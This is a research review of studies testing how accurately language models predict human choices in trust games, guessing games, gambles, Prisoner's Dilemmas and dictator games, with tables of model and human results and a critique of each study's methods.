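All six models that favoured people also sent less to an LLM than to an unlabelled player who couldn't return any money. GPT-4 sent an LLM $5.8. If it was as generous towards LLMs as towards anyone else, it should have sent about $6.3 even if it was certain that the LLM would keep everything. These models may have been less generous to LLMs, or something else in the prompt may have lowered the amounts. A sender may also mind more about a receiver who chooses to keep the money than about one who has no choice.

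The prompts differed in more than the partner label. For a human receiver, Xie and colleagues added the sentence "The other player is a real person" and left the rules unchanged. For an AI receiver, they rewrote the rules to say that the model was playing with "a complicated LLM" and referred to that player as "it". The word "complicated" alone could make a sender wary.

Another problem is that each prompt assigned the model one of 53 human characters, such as a teacher in Sydney, and told it to forget that it was an AI. The amounts are therefore closer to GPT-4's prediction of how a person would treat an LLM than to what GPT-4 itself would expect from one.

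### The reasons GPT-4 gave

Xie and colleagues had the models write out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing how much to send. Their paper quotes GPT-4's reasons for one character's choice with each kind of receiver.

The character sent all $10 when its partner was a person. It believed in "the goodness and fair play in people" and expected the partner to return at least the original contribution. Since the $10 would become $30, its stated prediction was a return of at least a third, the share at which the sender breaks even. But the character also mentioned a generous upbringing and a wish to connect with strangers, and these preferences could explain the gift without any prediction.

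The character sent $5 when its co-player was an LLM. It wondered whether the LLM would repay its trust or exploit it, and decided to spread the risk. It never wrote that an LLM would return less than a person. A cautious sender who expected the same average return from both but was less sure about the LLM could have written the same thing and sent the same amount.

These reasons are good evidence that GPT-4 could connect the partner label with the chance of repayment, but much weaker evidence that this connection determined how much it sent. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) criticises Xie and colleagues on this point, citing research that found models' written reasoning unreliable as a guide to why they act as they do. Both passages also come from a single character, and Xie and colleagues don't count how often the other 52 mentioned exploitation.

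### Newer models

No later study seems to have repeated this comparison in a trust game with newer models. Recent trust-game experiments have mostly varied other factors. Some, such as *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), again gave the sender a human character.

Newer models differ in how much they trust a co-player who isn't labelled as human or AI. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) scored 25 models on a trust index. The scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, while people typically send about half of their money. Because models vary so widely, a gap between human and AI receivers in GPT-4 is a poor guide to what any current model would do.

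Some models that reason before answering expect no repayment. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, February 2025) had models play ten rounds as the sender against programs that always returned 0, 50 or 100 per cent of what they received. When the prompt told OpenAI's o1-mini to maximise its profit, it reasoned that a profit-maximising receiver would keep everything, so it should send nothing. It earned 67 per cent of the maximum possible against the program that returned half and 33 per cent against the one that returned everything, which is what a sender gets by keeping $10 in every round.

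DeepSeek-R1 began with the same argument but then considered sending a small amount to test the receiver. It earned 90 and 75 per cent of the maximum against the same two programs. o1-mini expected nothing back and therefore sent nothing, so it never found out that its prediction was wrong.

When told to be helpful instead, o1-mini earned 89 and 79 per cent, which required sending money. The instruction changed its goal and perhaps also its prediction, since it may have assumed that the receiver had the same goal. Yan and colleagues asked for a quick number and no reasoning in their chains, so they would miss an expectation that a model forms by working through the game. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini expected very few receivers to return anything, which suggests that o1-mini was not unusual.

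The closest test of newer models with both human and AI labels used trust ratings rather than a trust game. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The gap grew when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent".

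The same models behaved quite differently when they had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. They saw ten past predictions from each; one predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Most models favoured the algorithm, often even when the human had the better record.

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The average gap in ratings had almost disappeared, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the algorithm. All six models rated the algorithm higher more often than expected by chance. In the betting test, they usually chose whichever predictor had the better record.

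These ratings measure competence, whereas a sender in the trust game has to judge whether the receiver will choose to return money. Newer models could rate AIs as more capable than earlier models did without predicting that AIs will return more. Still, all eight models had a stated preference for humans in 2024, and within two years their successors no longer showed it. That change is a good reason not to assume that Xie and colleagues' result still holds.

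## How accurately models predict the depth of human reasoning

A model that expects humans to reason less deeply than AIs may still be wrong about how deeply humans reason. The guessing game is a good test of this because it has human data going back three decades, and a simple calculation gives the guess that would have won. The old data still seem to reflect how people play. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (August 2026) found that the numbers its participants suggested were statistically indistinguishable from the first guesses of Nagel's subjects.

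### Sixteen experiments with one player replaced

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) put language models in the place of one participant in 16 guessing games from five earlier papers, including Nagel's. It tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest Llama 3.1. The games had between 2 and 24 players, and the winning fraction was a half, two-thirds or 0.7. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,000 answers in all.

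In the prompt, Alekseenko and colleagues gave the model the rules and described its opponents, for example as undergraduates or as the audience of game theory conferences. They also told the model that it belonged to the same group and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. They compared the models' guesses with the ones people had made in the original experiments, rather than having the models play against anyone.

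In an earlier version of the paper, all the models except Llama guessed lower than people in every game with a published human average. In the October 2025 revision, GPT-4o mini sometimes guessed higher than people. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. But a player who predicts the human average perfectly should guess well below it, so low guesses alone don't show that models overestimate people. In Nagel's half version, students averaged 27.05, so the target was about 13.5. In the two-thirds version, they averaged 36.73, and the target was about 24.5.

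Alekseenko and colleagues compare the models with the human averages, not with these targets. The table adds the targets, which are each human average multiplied by the winning fraction. (Including the model's own guess in the average would lower them by less than half a point.) The first number in each model's cell is its average guess with the original wording, from the earlier version of the paper. The second comes from the revised version, which also includes a disguised game in which contestants on a TV show put stones into a pot.

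| | Students, half | Students, two-thirds | First-year economics students, two-thirds | Game theory audience, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Winning target | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 / 10.5 | 17.8 / 17.0 | 22.8 / 21.8 | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.4 / 6.1 | 9.8 / 13.6 | 13.5 / 21.1 | 2.7 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 / 21.7 | 21.2 / 22.6 | 23.7 / 26.4 | 5.9 / 7.6 |
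| GPT-4o mini | 14.7 / 23.2 | 18.0 / 29.0 | 22.6 / 29.5 | 4.1 / 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 42.1 / 0.0 | 35.7 / 0.0 | 41.8 / 4.0 | 37.8 / 0.0 |

When their guesses are compared with the targets, the models don't consistently overestimate how deeply people reason. GPT-4o guessed too high in two of the four games and too low in the other two, and each error was in the same direction with both wordings. With the original wording, its guesses imply expected averages of 34 in the half game, 32 from the students in the two-thirds game, 36 from the economics students and 9 from the game theorists. These averages imply too little reasoning from the players in the half game and the economics students, and too much from the students in the two-thirds game and the game theorists.

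Some of these errors were unavoidable. The average guesses of the two student groups in the two-thirds games differed by more than seven points, and a model could not have worked out from the descriptions which group would guess higher. The mean of the two groups' averages was 33, and the mean of GPT-4o's two implied predictions was 34.

Llama's guesses don't provide useful evidence of what it predicts. It guessed higher than every other model in these four games in the earlier version of the paper, but lower than the others in the revised version, where it mostly chose 0 with the TV show wording.

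A model's average can also be more accurate than its individual guesses. In the half game with the original wording, Gemini averaged 13.42, almost exactly on target, but its guesses had a standard deviation of 19.47. Since no guess can be below 0, it must have made many very low guesses and a few very high ones. Claude's average was further from the target, but its guesses had a standard deviation of only 3.12.

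Whether to compare a model's guess with the human average or with the target depends on what the model was trying to do. Teo describes these models as landing far short of people because they guessed around 18 when people guessed 37. That criticism is fair for Teo's purpose of finding out whether models can stand in for human subjects. But a model trying to win should be compared with the target, which a guess of 18 misses by only 6.5.

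The prompt makes the models' aim harder to determine. A model told that it has the same skills as a group of students may try to beat them or play the part of a student. It may also reason that players like itself will make the same guess, which leads directly to a guess of 0.

### Experts, quick thinkers and angry people

The models responded strongly to descriptions of their opponents' expertise. When the opponents changed from economics students to game theorists, the average human guess fell by 10 points and the target by 7. With the original wording, the average guess fell by 11 points for Gemini, 15 for Claude, 18 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

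This is the clearest case of models overestimating how deeply people reason. The four models' guesses imply that they expected the game theorists to average between 4 and 11, but the actual average was 19. In level-k terms, an average of 19 is about 2.4 steps of reasoning, while the models expected between 3.7 and 6.2. Game theorists know the equilibrium, but they also know that not everyone else will choose it. The models that played the equilibrium against experts in Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's experiment would almost certainly have lost to this audience.

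In four of the games, opponents were described by their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the original experiment, people with high scores guessed lower. All the models except Llama clearly predicted this. In the half game, Claude's guesses averaged 3 against high scorers and 27 against low scorers.

But Claude's guesses against low scorers are too high to be best responses to any sensible prediction. In the two-thirds version, it guessed 42 on average, which would be right only if the other players averaged 63, well above the average of random guesses. Claude was probably playing the part of a low scorer. In one answer, it wrote that someone with a low score goes with their first instinct. It calculated that two-thirds of 50 is about 33, then chose 35 to be safe.

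The games with emotional opponents have the same problem. In the original experiment, angry people reasoned less well than a control group, while sad people did about as well. With the original wording, all five models guessed higher against angry opponents than against calm ones, although Llama's increase was tiny. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o also guessed higher against sad opponents, by 4, 19 and 9 points. They may have wrongly expected sadness to impair people's reasoning. They may also have been acting sad themselves, since the prompt put them in the same group as their opponents.

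### The two-player game

The models didn't solve the two-player version, in which 0 is always a best response. Against a first-year student, four of them averaged between 21 and 26 with the original wording, and Llama averaged 45. Every model except Llama guessed lower against people from economics and psychology conferences, although the opponent's expertise doesn't change the best choice.

A guess of 24 beats a student who guesses 35, so these answers would often have won. But they show that the models' reasoning missed what is special about this game, which is that 0 is at least as good as any other guess whatever the opponent does. For the revised version, Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations, and it found none that showed why this is true. Models that chose 0 could also give the wrong reason. In one answer, Gemini argued that everybody's reasoning ends up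 at 0, which is the argument for the equilibrium in larger groups.

People also find this version hard. Only 10 per cent of the students in the original experiment and 37 per cent of the conference audience chose 0. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may well find the answer. But failures like this are a reason to be cautious about the implied predictions in the larger games, which assume that the models choose best responses.

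### Newer models against recorded players

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models by entering them into guessing games that people had already played on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. It measured how often each model would have won, which is a better test of a guess than its distance from the human average.

| Model | Sessions won |
|---|---|
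| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% |

Huang and colleagues take the low win rates as a sign that the task is still difficult. How low they are depends on group size, because an average player wins about 17 per cent of games in a group of six but only 5 per cent in a group of twenty. The results don't include a chance rate for comparison.

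The differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that doesn't reason before it answers, won twice as often as GPT-5.4, a reasoning model released in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, did only slightly better than GPT-5.4. These two reasoning models may have lost because they overestimated how far people would reason towards 0, not because they reasoned badly. Win rates can't confirm this, because a model can also lose by guessing too high. Claude Opus 5, also from July 2026, won almost as often as GPT-4.1, so newer models aren't always worse at this.

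Huang and colleagues also had models predict what individual people would do in a range of economic games. Given a person's choices in earlier rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 5, missed the next choice by 17.7 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Given only the person's behaviour in other games, every general-purpose model missed by more than 25 points. As a rough comparison, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average if people's choices were spread evenly over the scale, which they aren't. The models don't seem to have learned much about a person from the other games.

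Models were better at predicting what people do on average than how much people differ. Across nine tasks that included games and personality surveys, the leading general-purpose models reproduced 53 to 70 per cent of the human standard deviation. Their averages were off by about a quarter to a half of a human standard deviation. In a large guessing game, the target depends only on the average, so a model can underestimate how much people's guesses vary and still choose well, but in a group of three, one unexpectedly high guess can decide who wins.

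### Gambles and motives

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models overestimate people. It studied models' predictions of how people choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, with no co-player involved. "Rational" here means choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, so the study tests whether models expect people to calculate well, not how many steps ahead models expect people to think.

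The human choices came from 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting a person's choice, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of picking the option with the higher expected value, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices.

The overestimate seems to be real, because Liu and colleagues found similar results when they asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, with slightly lower correlations with expected value. Predictions of one person's choice are weaker evidence, because a forecaster could pick the better gamble every time while knowing that people often choose the worse one. If 60 per cent of people took the better gamble in every problem, for example, it would always be the best prediction for any one person.

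When the models didn't write out their reasoning, their predictions were less rational but not much more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, sometimes seemed to predict that people would ignore the probabilities completely.

In a second experiment, run in April and May 2024, models saw someone choose one group of sweets over others and judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others presumably likes it a lot. People make these judgements almost exactly as if the person choosing were rational, and GPT-4o's rankings of 47 choices correlated with theirs at 0.97. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

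Models may therefore have learned how people expect each other to behave rather than how they actually behave. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so they couldn't compare people's predictions with the models' directly. But they cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really were, which may be the same mistake models make when they overestimate people's rationality.

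No published study seems to have repeated the gambling predictions with current models, but there is reason to expect the same error from them, or a larger one. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that models' own gambles have become more risk-neutral over time, and suggests that newer models are better at applying a simple rule of maximising expected value. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models predicted that people would choose much as the models themselves did. If a new model still used its own choices as a guide to people's, it would expect even more rationality from people than GPT-4o did. But it could also have learned to predict people's choices separately from its own, and only a new test of its predictions would show whether it had.

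### Imitating people and predicting them

The 11–20 money request game seems to give the opposite result, with models reasoning less deeply than people. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 is the obvious choice and counts as level 0, so 19 is level 1, 18 is level 2, and so on. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each between February and April 2024. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20, while people typically asked for 17, which is level 3.

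Gao and colleagues are clearly right to conclude that the models failed to behave like people, but this doesn't show that the models failed to predict people. The prompt described the co-player only as "another player", and nobody asked the models to predict what that player would do.

The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse, because even a model that predicted people perfectly wouldn't answer as they do. A model that correctly predicted its co-player would ask for 17 should ask for 16, which would earn it 36 shekels. If it predicted that most people ask for 17, it might ask for 16 in all 1,000 runs. It would then have failed Gao and colleagues' test, which compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's.

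A request for 19 is also consistent with several predictions. A player receives the amount requested, plus 20 if the co-player asks for exactly one more. If the co-player is equally likely to choose any of the ten numbers, asking for 19 earns 21 on average, while asking for 18 or 20 earns 20. So 19 is the best response both for a player who expects a random choice and for one who expects 20.

Some models weren't choosing the best response to any prediction of their co-player's move. Claude 3 Opus explained that it chose large numbers out of fairness, so that its co-player could earn more. It and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes thought that the bonus went to the player who asked for one more, not one less. GPT-4 said it chose 19 because it disliked losses, but it made the same choice in a version of the game that removed this reason. Such answers reflect preferences, misread rules or explanations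 made up afterwards, so they can't be used to infer what the models predict people will do.

Memory may explain why the same generation of models seemed more sophisticated than people in the guessing game. When Gao and colleagues asked models to reproduce the instructions of both games, the models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the guessing game and almost never for the 11–20 game. A model could therefore remember what people do in the guessing game but would have to work it out in the 11–20 game. The payoffs also differ. Each step down in the 11–20 game gives up a shekel for certain, whereas choosing a lower number in the guessing game has no penalty unless it makes the player lose.

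Giving the models human examples brought their answers closer to people's. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the choices and reasons from the original experiment was the only model whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Gao and colleagues think it had just copied those data. Even if it had learned something more general, it would have learned to play like people, which in most games differs from playing well against them.

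Many other studies test imitation in this way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 that compared models with people in strategic games between 2022 and 2026, and all of them found at least one measurable difference. These differences are a problem for researchers who want to replace human subjects with models. But they don't show how well the models understand people unless the researchers also ask the models for predictions or can infer them from the models' choices.

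### Ranking humans and rating them

The models Kim tested predicted that humans would reason less deeply than AIs, while those Liu and colleagues tested overestimated how rational people are. These findings are compatible because only the second compares predictions with what people did.

Kim's median guess of 20 against humans implies an expected average of 30. That average places humans well below AIs in depth of reasoning, but it still corresponds to about half a step more reasoning than Nagel's students showed.

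Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4o to predict which gambles monkeys would choose. It predicted that monkeys would choose less rationally than people, but its predictions for monkeys matched people's actual choices better than its predictions for people did.

Whether Kim's models rated humans too highly also depends on which humans are used for comparison, since the prompt didn't specify. An average of 30 is too low for Nagel's students and much too high for the game theorists. It is almost exactly right for the first-year economics students, and a guess of 20 against them would have been within half a point of the target.

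## How accurately models predict human cooperation

About 37 per cent of people cooperate when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Researchers can compare a language model with this figure in three ways, which they often treat as the same test.

| Task | What the researcher asks | What a model that matches people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How many of 100 people will cooperate? | Answer 37 |
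| Imitating | You are a person in this game. What do you choose? | Cooperate in 37 runs out of 100 |
| Playing as itself | You are in this game. What do you choose? | Cooperate in 37 runs out of 100, though it has no reason to |

Only a forecast is a prediction about a co-player. A model imitating people also needs some information about what they do, but it can fail for other reasons, such as giving the same answer on every run. A model playing as itself may be able to predict people's choices exactly and still play differently. In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent, but both could still have correctly forecast that people would cooperate 37 per cent of the time.

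Researchers sometimes use a model's play to forecast what people will do in a new game, assuming that the model plays like a person. This is the researchers' prediction, and the model might give a different one if asked what people will do.

### Averages, groups and individuals

The average cooperation rate is easier to predict than individual choices, because errors about different people cancel out, but knowing it helps little in predicting what any one person will do. If 37% of players cooperate, a forecaster who gives every player a 0.37 chance of cooperating has an average squared error of 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.233. A forecaster who knows nothing and always predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25. To do much better, a forecaster has to know what makes some people cooperate and others defect.

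A group's average can also hide very different kinds of player. In December 2014, more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played two-player games with varying payoffs, and the experimenters sorted them into types:

- Optimists (20 per cent) cooperated if mutual cooperation paid more than defecting against a cooperator.
- Pessimists (21 per cent) cooperated if that made their worst possible result better.
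- Envious players (30 per cent) cooperated only if doing so couldn't leave them behind the co-player.
- Trustful players (17 per cent) always cooperated.
- The other 12 per cent followed no clear pattern.

By these rules, only the trustful players reliably cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players with no pattern cooperate half the time, the average cooperation rate is 17 + 6 = 23 per cent. In a stag hunt the optimists also cooperate, which raises the average to 43 per cent. A model that cooperated in 23 per cent of its Prisoner's Dilemma runs would match the first average, but it could still miss the second if it didn't account for the optimists.

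*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety is lost when models imitate people; it did not ask the models for forecasts. Nine open models took the place of people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player had several neighbours on a network. The researchers used Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because it came closest to the human average. On a grid where everybody had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. Llama 4's agents averaged 29.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. When the neighbours changed every round, the standard deviation was 20.9 points for people and 4.7 for Llama 4.

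The match was better on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, with standard deviations of 15.8 points for people and 14.8 for Llama 4. But the agents there still responded differently from people to their neighbours' latest choices. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some of the fluctuations in cooperation more realistic but didn't correct those responses.

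### Playing 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, November 2025) also uses the Barcelona experiment as its benchmark. It reports how Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B played the same 121 games. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating against a defector ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15. The games include Prisoner's Dilemmas, stag hunts and games in which cooperating is always better.

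The models played the games as themselves and made no forecasts, despite the word "predict" in the paper's title. The prompt gave each model the standard role of a helpful assistant and didn't ask it to act like a person. Cera Palatsi and colleagues then compared each model's cooperation rate with the human rate in each game. They report the mean squared difference, and the table gives its square root as a typical error.

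| | Average cooperation | Typical error per game, in percentage points | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 18 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 25 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 31 | 0.78 |

The equilibrium, in the last row, has an average 2 points from the human average, closer than any model's, but its typical error in a single game is the largest in the table. It predicts far too much cooperation in some games and far too little in others, and these errors mostly cancel out in the average.

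Llama's play resembled people's only after the researchers changed how they prompted it and filtered its answers. When they asked for a one-word answer, Llama chose almost at random. They got better results by asking it to work through the payoffs in a long answer, then using Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic and extract the choice from the rest. They had also rewritten the instructions, partly because models kept trying to "beat" the other player in games where that hurt both. The finding therefore applies only to filtered answers from one model, which the researchers chose from three because it matched the human data best.

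Games that nobody has run with people are a fairer test, because a model can't have memorised human results for them. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 more games, 20 times each, with payoffs outside the original ranges, and preregistered the results as hypotheses about people. Llama usually cooperated when the payoff for cooperating with a defector was at least as high as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which is also the envious players' rule. It cooperated much less when defecting against a cooperator paid more than mutual cooperation. Its choices looked random when both of the varying payoffs were close to zero. Nobody had run these games with people, so nobody yet knows whether the hypotheses are right.

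Qwen's play was much closer to the equilibrium (a correlation of 0.93) than to human play. In many of these games, one action is better whatever the co-player does, and a model can find it without predicting anything, so this result doesn't show that Qwen expects its co-players to be rational.

### Fixed and changing partners

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Gao and Raffo asked models more explicitly to imitate people. They had small versions of Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen play 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the two moves called blue and yellow. They told each model that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and that it should maximise its total points. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the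 defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned 0.

In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept one partner throughout and in 28.5 per cent when their partners changed. This makes sense because a player who will meet the same partner again has more reason to build trust and avoid retaliation.

The models showed little sign of this pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent when partners changed, and Falcon's stayed above 87 per cent. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 per cent. Only Phi with a fixed partner cooperated less than people did.

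The models imitated people poorly in these results, but they may still have predicted people's choices correctly. Gao and Raffo never asked the models what a partner would do, and we can't infer it from the models' moves, especially in the condition where they differed most from people. If the partner changes every round, a player whose only goal is points should defect whatever it expects the partner to do. Qwen either had another goal, didn't follow the instruction or had a habit of choosing blue.

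The models also had different experiences from the people. They played with other AI agents, and in the changing-partner condition the other agent had no memory, so it couldn't reward cooperation or punish defection. People in that condition had good reason to stop cooperating because their partners defected most of the time, while Qwen's partners never defected.

Qwen's co-players also explain its high earnings. It made 300 points in each condition, while people with changing partners averaged 157. Qwen's strategy of always cooperating would have done badly against those people. If they had gone on cooperating in 28.5 per cent of rounds, a player who always cooperated would have earned about 86 points, and one who always defected about 186. A model that always cooperated with strangers would earn far less than it could, even if it predicted their behaviour perfectly.

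### Building better imitators

A model that gives the same answer every time can't reproduce the variation in a group's answers. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) addressed this by giving copies of GPT-4o different instructions and using their combined answers as a forecast. They began with the 11–20 money request game, in which a player gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Unmodified GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of runs. Only 12 per cent of the 108 people in the original experiment asked for 19, and most of the others asked for 17 or 18.

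Manning and Horton built their agents in four steps:

1. They wrote ten prompts that described different ways of playing, such as reasoning one to three steps ahead or picking low numbers at random. All ten also told the model that it was a human being with the usual biases.
2. They had GPT-4o play the game 100 times with each prompt.
3. They calculated which mixture of prompts came closest to the human answers. The best mixture gave 47 per cent of the weight to reasoning one to three steps ahead and 34 per cent to anything from zero to five steps.
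4. They tested this mixture, without changing it, on two variants of the game for which human data already existed.

The fourth step guards against agents that just copy the data. Manning and Horton tested this with agents that each always picked the same number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these agents reproduced the original human answers exactly, but they did worse than unmodified GPT-4o on both variants because they couldn't adapt. A set of historical figures failed even on the original game, where the best mix the procedure found was 89 per cent Julius Caesar.

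For the main test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one of them once. The agents, which the researchers had built months earlier, gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as unmodified GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model did. A cognitive hierarchy model resembles level-k reasoning, except that each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

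If unmodified GPT-4o gave a 10 per cent chance to the number a person picked, the new agents would typically give it about 15 per cent. The agents also improve on methods that economists have used for decades. Because Manning and Horton chose the games at random, the result should hold across the other 880,000 or so games.

Some of the gain over GPT-4o may come just from less certain predictions. The comparison averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which heavily penalises a forecaster who gives almost no chance to something that happens. If people split evenly between two numbers, a forecaster who gives one 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent scores the same as one who always gives 30 per cent to the number chosen. A forecaster who gives each number 50 per cent scores 1.67 times as high, without knowing anything about why people choose either number.

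These games also test coordination more than generosity. Under eight of the 11 bonus rules, the players can earn the bonus together, at least for some ranges of numbers. For example, they might pick the same number, or two numbers with an even sum. Predicting such choices is a different skill from predicting who will give up money to help a stranger.

### Forecasts of generosity

For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) collected the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to GPT-4 and asked it to imagine 1,000 people from the country in question and estimate how many would make each choice. Dictators don't have to predict another player's response, so these forecasts concern only people's preferences.

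GPT-4 predicted more generosity than people showed in 74 of the 94 standard experiments. The table compares its predictions with what people did. The averages cover all 94 experiments, and the other rows cover the 41 with detailed results.

| | GPT-4's forecast | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given away | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gave nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Gave half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Gave everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

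GPT-4 correctly forecast that people would cluster at giving nothing, half and everything. Its biggest mistake was expecting too many people to give everything, which added 13 points to its predicted average, about as much as the whole overestimate. Its forecast for even splits may be too low partly because, when GPT-4 grouped several amounts together, the researchers divided the number of people evenly among those amounts, which would flatten a peak at half.

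GPT-4 also overestimated generosity in the other experiments. In some, dictators could take money from the other person as well as give it. GPT-4 correctly predicted fewer gifts in this version, but it also predicted that dictators would give money on balance, when in fact they took it. In another set, dictators had to give everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. When the verb was "boost", 5 per cent of people were generous, and when the selfish option was to "steal", 29 per cent were. GPT-4 predicted 37 and 55 per cent.

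GPT-4 was no more accurate about widely cited experiments than about obscure ones, so remembering famous results doesn't seem to have helped it much. The published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), added GPT-4o and found that it overestimated altruism too.

GPT-4 Turbo made a similar mistake in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025) found that the model expected people to cooperate more than they actually do. The study also had the model play as itself. *GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision-making situations*, a summary of an earlier version by SAFE, the German research institute that ran the experiment, reports that GPT-4 cooperated in 93 per cent of cases after the first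 mover had cooperated and in 68.5 per cent after the first mover had defected, compared with 47 and 16 per cent for people. These replies show GPT-4's own preferences rather than its predictions about people, though both may have the same cause if the model used its own behaviour to predict theirs.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably don't all share their optimism. In Yan and colleagues' trust-game experiments, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast underestimated how much money people return. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini expected hardly any cooperation from an unlabelled co-player.

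### Forecasts from messages

GPT-5 seems to predict people's choices better when it has information about the players. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave it messages that people had written to each other before playing one of three laboratory games, and asked it to forecast what the players would do. Human judges read the same messages and earned money for accurate forecasts.

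GPT-5 consistently beat the human judges and scored well above chance. It was most accurate when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages. Almost all of its advantage came from correctly predicting cooperation. Both GPT-5 and the judges had trouble spotting players who were about to defect.

This weakness is understandable, because a player who plans to exploit a partner has good reason to write what a cooperator would write. When two players want the same thing, they have no reason to mislead each other, so their messages are good evidence of what they will do.

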